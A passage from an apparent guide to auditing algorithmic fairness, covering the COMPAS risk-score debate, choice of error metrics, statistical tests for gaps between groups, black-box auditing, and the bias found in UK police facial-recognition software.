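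Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as positive. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the disparity grows if only high scores count, with 16% of Black defendants who did not reoffend scored high, against 5% of white ones. The response also wrongly concludes that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black ones. ProPublica based this on its calculation that a higher score raises the odds of reoffending more for white defendants. But white defendants start from a lower base rate, and ProPublica's own table shows that 59% of those with higher scores reoffended, against 63% of their Black counterparts.

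Other researchers supported the claim that a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for both races. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reported that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. However, COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men, so a court that took the scores at face value would treat women too harshly.

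Chouldechova's identity explains how both racial patterns can arise from the same scores. At the published base rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be 1.6 times that for white defendants even if precision and false negative rates were equal. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have required COMPAS to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

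*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they measured different things. The arithmetic supports this, though the correction weakens Northpointe's case a little by widening the difference in precision from four points to six. But each side also drew a broader conclusion than its figures could support. ProPublica showed that false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants, which matters a great deal if they lead to jail. If a court gave high-risk defendants 12 months and everyone else 2, for example, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. But that disparity doesn't show that COMPAS treated equally risky people differently. Northpointe showed that judges could read a score in roughly the same way for either race, but not that the score was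 free of bias.

Neither analysis could settle that question, partly because the label is arrest rather than crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders, that distorts the base rates, precision and error rates. Northpointe also kept its formula secret.

Courts still had choices despite the proofs. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a "high risk" label no longer meant the same for both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested changing the consequences of a high score, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic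 monitoring, so that a false alarm does less harm. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not made any changes.

### The objection from differing risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor test of fairness even when the labels are perfect, because they depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on the decision rule. Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact risk of reoffending, either 10% or 60%, and detains everyone whose risk is 60%. A group with a larger share of defendants at 60% will have a higher false positive rate, even though the court applies the same rule to every group.

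| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 10% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| Defendants at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 650 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 14% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

The court applies the same rule to everyone, but the error rates resemble those for COMPAS. To equalise the false positive rates, it could release about 338 of the 500 high-risk people in group C, or detain about 185 people in group D whose risk is 10%. Either way, it would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

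Economists call this problem "infra-marginality". Discrimination, in the sense of holding one group to a stricter standard, happens at the margin, where a slightly different risk would change the decision, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin. Precision, Northpointe's preferred metric, has the same weakness when risks vary more than in this example.

The Broward data show how equalising error rates could harm people in both groups. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which puts the best threshold at a risk of 25%. Equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. They conclude that the standard would be too strict for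 white defendants and too lenient for Black defendants, and that the leniency would expose Black communities to more crime.

The higher false positive rate for Black defendants also did not come from worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model that ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. They then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same score. The false positive rates became equal once the 76% had fallen to 57%, barely better than chance. At that point, the Black defendants who were still detained were no longer the riskiest and had been selected largely by chance.

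*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* instead proposes estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics if necessary, and applying one threshold to everyone. It allows exceptions, for example where detention does more harm to one group or where a lender wants to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A later version extends the paper's criticism to causal definitions of fairness.

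Some critics reply that risk scores and decisions raise different questions. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. On this view, a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness but doesn't prove it. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* adds that we don't consider ordinary hiring unfair just because it lacks calibration, so it is hard to see why algorithms should need calibration to be fair.

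Others object to taking the differences in risk as given. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proposes treating groups equally regardless of measured risk where oppression has caused the difference. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they count only departures from profit maximisation as bias. He would study how decisions affect people's welfare. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributed to the different rates of reoffending, but they don't think an algorithm is unfair for reflecting those rates accurately. Researchers also disagree about how much equal error rates would reduce public safety, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) considers the effect exaggerated.

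The philosopher Brian Hedden makes an argument similar to Corbett-Davies and Goel's, using an example about predicting coin tosses. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. One important difference is that a coin's chance of landing heads is a fact about the coin, while a defendant's "60% risk" depends on what the court knows. With better information, the 500 people at 60% in group C might divide into 300 at nearly 100% and 200 at nearly zero, and the court could release the 200.

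The objection is right that unequal error rates don't prove discrimination. The rates still matter because they show who is harmed when the system has too little information, and a large gap is a good reason to look for better information or a less harmful response to a high score. The case for a single threshold also depends on accurate risk estimates, which an organisation with doubtful labels doesn't have.

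### A procedure for choosing

The assessor should consider the label before choosing a metric. If the earlier checks cast doubt on the label, the assessor should get a better one or, if that isn't possible, compare selection rates and explain why the other figures are unreliable.

The choice of metric also depends on whether people receive a score or a decision from the system. If a judge or doctor sees a score, the assessor should check calibration for each group. If a threshold turns the score into a decision, error rates at that threshold also matter, because they describe what happens to the people affected. Many systems need both tests.

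The error rate should be calculated over the people whom the more serious error would wrong. This means using the false negative rate when qualified people might miss out, and the false positive rate when innocent people might come under suspicion. If both errors are serious, equalised odds is the natural choice. The report should include precision when staff act on the output or when a false positive harms the person selected.

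Error rates don't measure how much harm each error does. As an alternative, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes putting a value on each combination of decision and outcome. Suppose a loan is worth 10 points to someone who repays and −5 to someone who defaults, while a refusal is worth zero. The average applicant then gains 3.5 points in group A and 0.8 in group B. The more precise system has a worse impact ratio, 0.40, but would raise group B's average to 1.4. The point values are debatable, but this method makes them explicit so that people can debate them.

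The people affected by an AI system should have a say in which fairness metric is used. *I think this is fair* (2025) studied which metrics people chose for AI decisions about credit. None of the 26 participants who focused on outcomes chose demographic parity, which AI experts often use, and only six used the same metric for every characteristic they examined. The group is too small to represent the public, but the result suggests that experts shouldn't assume their usual metric matches other people's idea of fairness.

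The assessor should name a main metric before seeing results, report the other metrics alongside it and state which gaps the organisation will accept. The plan should also specify whether to compare groups by difference or by ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists published decision diagrams that can help, but people still have to decide whose losses matter most. The procedure leads to different choices for three common tasks.

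| Task | Main metric | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | False negative rate: creditworthy applicants refused | Share of borrowers who default; calibration if scores set the interest rate |
| Cancer screening | False negative rate: cancers missed | False positive rate; calibration if doctors see a score |
| Fraud investigation | False positive rate: honest claimants investigated | Selection rate; share of investigations that find fraud |

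**Lending.** Repayment is a fairly trustworthy label for borrowers, but no one knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the false negative rate can only be given as a range. The choice of main metric is also open to challenge. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) describes Stefan Buijsman's argument, based on the philosopher John Rawls, that the metric should track the finances of the worst-off group. In simulations, loans that borrowers could not repay did by far the most damage, which favours a metric based on false positives. The argument is persuasive for expensive credit that can ruin a borrower, but for an ordinary loan with protection for people who fall behind, a wrongful refusal may do more harm.

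**Cancer screening.** A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm means worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. Biopsies provide good labels for the patients who have them, but the hospital also has to follow up the patients it cleared to count missed cancers. If one group has more cancer, equal selection rates make little sense, and precision will differ even when the test has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose 1% of one group and 0.5% of another have the disease, and the system misses 10% of cancers and recalls 5% of healthy patients in both. About 15% of recalled patients in the first group have cancer, against 8% in the second. The hospital should also set a maximum share of missed cancers for every group.

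**Fraud investigation.** The more serious error is investigating an honest claimant. Nobody knows how many of the claimants who weren't investigated were committing fraud, but if few were, the false positive rate can still be estimated closely. Suppose an office investigates 50 of 1,000 claimants and finds fraud in 10 cases. If at most a tenth of the other 950 are committing fraud, the false positive rate is between 4.0% and 4.5%, while the false negative rate could be anything from zero to 90%. The office can therefore compare groups' false positive rates quite reliably, provided that its investigators judge fraud by the same standard in every group. If investigations of one group find fraud less often, the office may be investigating its members on weaker grounds, or the group may commit less fraud. To tell which, the office has to look at cases close to the threshold for investigation.

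## Telling a real gap from chance

Suppose that in a test, hiring software rejects 12 of 40 qualified applicants aged 55 and over, and 80 of 400 qualified younger applicants. The false negative rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 percentage points. But if the software had accepted four more of the older applicants, the rates would have been equal. A different batch of applicants could easily have produced that result, so the assessor needs to know how much the gap might vary by chance.

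Although the test covered everyone who applied last year, chance still matters because an assessment usually has to predict how the system will treat future applicants, and last year's are only a sample of the people who might apply. The employer may object that chance is irrelevant, but that is true only of last year's results. The software wronged 12 older applicants that year, whether or not the gap is statistically significant.

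### Putting an interval around the gap

A confidence interval is a range of values for the true gap that fit the data reasonably well. To calculate it, the assessor needs the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one batch of applicants to another:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = √(0.00525 + 0.00040) = 0.075, or 7.5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap:

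10 ± 1.96 × 7.5 = about −5 to +25 points

If the assessor repeated the test on many new batches and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Here the software may reject qualified older applicants far more often than younger ones, or slightly less often.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 40 older applicants, who contribute 0.00525 of the 0.00565 under the square root. Testing 4,000 younger applicants instead of 400 would shorten the interval by only half a percentage point at each end. A company can therefore have a huge dataset and know very little about a small group within it.

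### How many people an assessment needs

Before collecting data, the assessor can work out how many people it would take to detect a gap of a given size. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the gap is real, four out of five such tests would produce an interval that excludes zero. For true rates of 30% and 20%:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² = about 290

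The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With only 40 older and 400 younger applicants, the assessor would detect a true 10-point gap about a quarter of the time. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people, about 1,090 per group to tell 25% from 20%.

These figures count only qualified people, because the false negative rate is calculated from them alone. To find 290 qualified applicants in a group, the assessor needs 580 applicants if half are qualified and 1,450 if a fifth are. The group with the lower base rate is often also the smaller one, so its sample can include very few qualified people.

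### The four-fifths rule

Many assessors skip this arithmetic and check only whether the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group) is below 0.80. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, attributes it to a council responsible for making American agencies enforce employment law consistently.

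The ratio ignores how many people are involved, so it can suggest a gap that is only chance or miss a real one. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, well below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.80. If the employer had filled the eight places by lottery, each sex would have got exactly four only 35% of the time. Any other split gives a ratio of 0.60 or less, so a fair lottery would fail the rule 65% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also reports simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ.

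When groups are large, a real gap can pass the four-fifths rule. If a company selects 50% of 100,000 men and 45% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, even though 5,000 fewer women than men are selected. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4.6 to 5.4 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A larger ratio may still count as evidence if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A smaller ratio may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Software that treats 0.80 as a pass mark leaves out these exceptions.

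The EEOC's agenda includes plans to withdraw these guidelines and a separate proposal to end record-keeping requirements, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. According to the National Law Review, an agenda states what an agency intends and does not change the law. Ending the record-keeping requirements could affect measurement more than losing the rule itself.

### Testing dozens of groups

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no true gap. Assessors commonly flag a group when its p-value is below 5%, which is roughly equivalent to checking whether the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. An assessor who tests 40 groups this way should expect about two false alarms even if the system treats everyone alike. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

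There are two standard corrections. Suppose the five smallest p-values among the 40 groups are 0.0002, 0.001, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.03.

| Method | Rule for 40 groups | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Flag every p-value below 0.05 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Flag every p-value below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Rank the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.00125, and flag it and all smaller ones | 4 |

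Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict and is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the groups flagged. Both make real gaps harder to detect. With Bonferroni and 40 groups, detecting the gap between 30% and 20% takes about 610 qualified people per group, compared with 290 without a correction.

Correcting for many comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect, so a company that hopes to find nothing can add hundreds of unimportant groups until the correction hides a serious gap. A sensible plan is to name a few main comparisons in advance, such as women with men, and test them without correcting for the longer list. The assessor then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the longer list of intersectional groups and retests any flagged group on new data, where a false alarm will usually disappear.

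### Adapting the test to the size of the group

In very small groups, the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong as well as wide. If a system selects neither of the two people in a group, the group's estimated selection rate is 0%, and the estimated variance of that rate is 0 × 1 / 2 = 0. The interval is then calculated as if the group's true rate were known exactly.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that avoids this error. The assessor counts the people selected and not selected, inside and outside the group, and compares the group's selection rate with everyone else's. If all four counts are at least 30, the assessor uses a large-sample interval like the one above.

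If any count is below 30, the assessor uses a Bayesian estimate instead. The estimate starts from a "prior", an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which rates are likely. The default prior treats every combination of rates as equally likely. A computer updates the prior with the four counts, draws many plausible sets of rates from the updated version and calculates the gap for each set. The middle 95% of those gaps form a "credible interval", and the assessor reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero. The method also works for false negative rates, and the 12 rejections among 40 older applicants would count as a small-group case.

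Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example in which a model uses census data to predict who has a high income. For two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other", the large-sample interval runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too precise for two people. Bootstrapping, a common alternative that repeatedly resamples the data, gives the same interval, but the Bayesian interval runs from −19 to +49. For the 1,522 Black people in the same data, the large-sample interval (−13.0 to −9.7) and the Bayesian interval (−12.7 to −9.7) are almost the same.

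The prior matters a great deal in the smallest groups. When Ferrara based the prior on the training data, the interval for the two girls shrank to between −24 and +1. Most of that apparent precision came from the prior, so a report should state which one the assessor used.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how extreme a group's results must be before their test can show that the system disadvantages it.

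| Share of all people whom the system refuses | Refusals needed in the group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 people |
| 40% | 8 of 10 people |
| 50% | 9 of 10 people |
| 90% | 35 of 35 people |

The last row is a serious problem for hiring, where rejecting 90% of applicants is normal. The test can't detect a disadvantage to a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the software rejects all of them. An assessor should publish this limit for each group beside its result.

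Ferrara trained models on the COMPAS and census data, using 20 random splits into training and test sets, and checked groups defined by race, age, sex and their combinations. He compared the size-adaptive test with a simple rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small COMPAS group, the simple rule flagged a gap in roughly half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result in every split. In a large census group, the simple rule missed a gap of less than 10 points that the size-adaptive test detected. Changing the cut-off from 30 to any value between 10 and 1,000 hardly changed the number of gaps detected in the census data.

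These results are good evidence against using one fixed limit for groups of every size. They can't show how often the new test is right, because nobody knows the true gaps in real data. The procedure also tests each group separately at the 5% level, so an assessor with dozens of groups still has to correct for the number of tests.

### Auditing a closed system with few queries

Outside auditors who can only test a system by sending it queries have to pay for each one, and the company may limit how many they send. With simple random sampling, halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries.

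*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the closed system's answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two estimates. The auditor then queries the cases on which the models disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

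Hartmann and colleagues scored how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the scores between groups. They first audited a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. Their method took 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini infer people's occupations from about 50,000 biographies of women and men. Their method reached the same precision with 340 queries, while ordinary sampling needed 1,748.

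The method saves many queries, but its precision was modest for the second system, whose true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. An error of 0.02 could hide the smallest of these entirely. At the looser target of 0.05, the method needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling needed 212, but guessing "no gap" would have met the target with no queries, because all the true gaps were smaller than 0.05.

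The ranges are also less reliable when the small models differ greatly from the system they imitate. They contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the ranges as a guarantee when the models differ this much. The auditor also needs test cases with known labels and groups, and enough computing power to retrain the small models repeatedly.

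A company might also falsify its answers. The robust version of Ajarra and Basu's method guards against this by repeating each question with similar cases and taking the most common answer. In a test on COMPAS data where the owner had a 40% chance of corrupting each answer, the method's error rose from 0.019 to 0.021. The error of an audit that tried to reconstruct the whole model rose from zero to 0.074.

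### Setting a tolerance before looking

An interval that includes zero can also include large gaps. For the 40 older applicants, the data fit a gap of zero and a gap of 20 points about equally well, so it would be misleading for a company to announce that the assessment "found no gap". To claim that any gap is small, the company needs to decide in advance how large a gap is too large, and then obtain an interval that excludes gaps of that size. The table applies a tolerance of 5 points in either direction to four possible results.

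| Qualified people rejected in each group | Gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40; 80 of 400 | 10 points | −5 to +25 | Too little data to decide |
| 70 of 250; 50 of 250 | 8 points | 0.5 to 15.5 | Probably a real gap, but it may be within the tolerance |
| 300 of 1,000; 200 of 1,000 | 10 points | 6 to 14 | Gap exceeds the tolerance |
| 2,200 of 10,000; 2,000 of 10,000 | 2 points | 1 to 3 | Real gap within the tolerance |

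The last gap is statistically significant, meaning chance is an unlikely explanation. Its practical significance depends on what happens to the extra 200 people. An employer might accept the gap while looking for its cause if each person misses one job interview among many, but a tolerance of 5 points was far too high if they are patients whose cancer a hospital has missed.

Converting percentage points into people helps in setting the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, an employer with 2,000 qualified older applicants a year would accept up to 100 additional wrongful rejections among them. Before the test, the assessor and the organisation should agree a plan that records the tolerance, the reason for it and what they will do for each possible result. They should also check that the sample is large enough. If the true rate of wrongful rejection is 20% in both groups, they need about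 1,350 qualified people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest that an auditor could declare a breach only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit. This is a reasonable standard for imposing a penalty, but a poor one for approving a system, because small groups would almost never provide enough evidence to block approval. For approval, the whole interval should lie within the tolerance. If it doesn't, the organisation can combine several months of data or test more people from the small group. It can also have someone read the 12 rejected applications, which may reveal a fault that the statistics are too weak to detect.

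## Tracing a gap to missing data, proxy features or the threshold

A gap that is too large to be chance still needs an explanation, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a badly placed threshold needs to be moved, since more data won't fix it. But a new threshold won't help applicants whose files leave out the information that would show they can repay.

If the labels have passed the earlier checks, the assessor can start by recalculating each group's error rates at other thresholds, since this requires only the stored scores. If the gap almost disappears at nearby thresholds, the threshold in use is the likely cause. If it persists, the developer can retrain the model on samples of increasing size. A gap that narrows as the samples grow suggests missing data, while one that stays the same suggests a problem with the inputs or the type of model. The assessor then tests whether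 the inputs predict group membership and whether the scores depend on that information. If both are true, proxy features are a likely cause.

### Error rates across all thresholds

In a threshold sweep, the assessor calculates the false positive and false negative rates at, say, 100 thresholds and plots each rate separately, with a line for each group. If the lines separate only near the threshold in use, moving that threshold may be enough. If they cross, which group is worse off depends on where the organisation sets the threshold.

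Assessors should look at both the false positive and false negative rates. If a group has a higher false positive rate but a lower false negative rate than other groups at every threshold, its positive and negative cases both tend to score higher. A calibration check can show whether the scores are too high or more of the group's members really are high-risk. If both error rates are higher, the model is worse at telling the group's positive cases from its negative ones, and no single threshold will fix that.

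### The face-search tool on the UK police database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a shop's camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software scores each photograph for similarity and lists those above a threshold, and trained staff then compare the faces by eye. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software dates from 2020, and its maker, Cognitec, has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

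The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes its test of this software in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between women and men of three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any face above the threshold was a false positive. In another 3,513, the volunteer was in the database, so failing to return their face was a false negative.

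| Person in the photograph | False positive rate at threshold 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 | False negative rate at threshold 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
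| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the white rate is probably based on a single false match. The gap of about 10 percentage points is much more reliable, since the 95% interval for Black women runs from about 5% to 15%. At 0.70, the gap grows to 57 points even though the ratio falls to about 5, so the ratio alone would wrongly suggest an improvement.

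No group had false matches at 0.90, but a gap in missed matches appeared. The software missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

The sweep also suggests different causes for different groups. With the threshold at 0.80, the software made no false matches for white men and missed 1.2% of them. Asian men needed a threshold of 0.90 to avoid false matches, but the software then missed only 1.0% of them. Their scores are higher for both correct and incorrect matches, so the gap comes largely from using the same threshold for everyone. Black women also needed a threshold of 0.90, but the software then missed 9.9% of them. It separates correct from incorrect matches less well for this group, so the threshold is only part of the problem. These comparisons are rough because the laboratory published results only at steps of 0.05, and each group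 had fewer than 90 volunteers.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph appears in the results, who may become a suspect. The software usually confuses people with others from the same group, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted the mix of searches to match arrest figures, with the threshold at 0.70, white men made up 29% of false top matches but about 69% of arrests, while Black women made up 9% of false top matches but only 1% of arrests. As the laboratory stresses, the choice of searches strongly affects who appears in the results, but Black women still appear nine times as often as their share of arrests would suggest.

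### What the police and the Home Office did

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the gap. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

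Those figures don't measure how much useful information the police lost, because they don't separate right matches from wrong ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the true match rate by only about 7 percentage points. The loss could be larger in practice, since blurred camera images tend to get lower scores. To judge the decision, someone would need to check a sample of the lost matches against what investigators later found.

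The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office wrote in its summary that the police setting finds the right person, if they are in the database, in more than 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false matches is large. The Home Office also wrote that the software is more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". That wording is mild for a problem that probably affects the setting police use every day.

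The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late November 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, within one range of thresholds, the replacement made no errors for any group on the same photographs.

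Gaps returned outside that range. At a much higher threshold, the replacement missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. The laboratory also found the error-free range on the same photographs it used to measure the errors, and most of these were clear. Police will therefore need to repeat the sweep with camera images before choosing a threshold. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and has to balance fairness between groups against finding true matches.

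The Home Office regards checks by trained staff as the main safeguard in the meantime, but the inspectorate's November 2026 report gives reasons to doubt that they are enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and a few cases led to inappropriate action. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises legislation on independent bias testing and says forces can start adopting the replacement in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the gap.

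### More examples, better inputs or a different model

A threshold sweep can show that a model separates right from wrong less well for one group, but not why. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs. Two applicants with identical files may behave differently, and no model can tell them apart.
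- **Bias** is the difference between the best possible prediction and the typical prediction of models of the chosen type. A model that assumes a straight-line relationship will be wrong about a group for which the relationship is curved. This meaning of "bias" has nothing to do with prejudice.
- **Variance** is the extent to which predictions change when the developer retrains the model on a different sample. It tends to be high for groups with few examples.

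For squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, the three parts add up:

error = noise + bias + variance

gap between groups = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

Suppose a lender has detailed records for group A, and the best prediction from them for one type of applicant is a 90% chance of repayment. Repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, so the noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The records for group B are less detailed, and the best prediction for a similar type of applicant is 70%, so the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Among models trained on different samples, half predict 50% for these group B applicants and half predict 70%.

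| | Group A | Group B | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.09 | 0.21 | Record more about each applicant |
| Bias: (best prediction − average prediction)² | 0 | (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 | Use a more suitable model |
| Variance: average squared distance from the average prediction | 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | Collect more examples of group B |
| Total error | 0.09 | 0.23 | |

The gap is 0.14, and noise accounts for 0.12 of it. Spending the lender's whole budget on more examples of the same kind would reduce the gap by at most 0.01. The lender would do better to record something new, such as rent payments, if this helps predict repayment in group B.

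Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information, unless it makes avoidable errors. This is because the best possible model has no bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise. Closing that gap without new information would mean giving group A worse predictions than the lender could give it.

According to *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020), the same approach can help explain gaps in other metrics, including false negative rates. The sum is less simple for yes-or-no predictions because variance can reduce error. When the typical model is wrong about someone, a model that disagrees with it is right.

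Nobody knows the best possible prediction for a real applicant, so assessors have to infer the three parts from experiments. Usually the developer plots an error curve by training the model on samples of increasing size and measuring each group's error on the same test set. Repeating each step with several random samples reduces the influence of chance. In this invented example, two companies have the same gap of 7 points at their current sample size.

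| Training examples per group | Group A, both companies | Group B, first company | Group B, second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16% | 30% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 25% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 22% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 13% | 20% | 20% |

At the first company, group B's error is still falling faster than group A's, so more examples would probably narrow the gap. At the second company, group B's curve has levelled off, and doubling its data would waste money. It should try a more flexible type of model on the same data. If group B's error falls, the original model was too simple. If several quite different models level off at about 20% error for group B, the inputs probably lack the information needed to predict its outcomes. The company can then collect a new input for a few hundred people and see whether it helps.

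A flat curve can also come from inconsistent labels. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) describes noise as error due to disagreement over a case's label. If doctors disagree more often about scans of one group, better labels may help more than new inputs.

Testing a second model can narrow down the cause of a gap, as it did for the police software. The replacement made no errors on the test photographs, so they contained enough information to identify everyone, and noise can't explain the older software's gap. The cause must lie in how Cognitec designed or trained the older software. The published results don't show which, because the laboratory tested the finished product without retraining it.

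### Whether the inputs reveal the group

Proxy features can cause a gap even when every group has plenty of examples. To look for them, the assessor trains a separate model to predict group membership from the system's inputs and tests it on people who were not in its training data. If the groups are women and men, one measure is how often the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than a randomly chosen man. Guessing would score 50%, so a result of 90% means that sex can be predicted well from the inputs.

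A high figure is common and proves little by itself, because the system may not use that information. The assessor also has to find out whether the scores depend on it. The three main ways to do this can give different answers.

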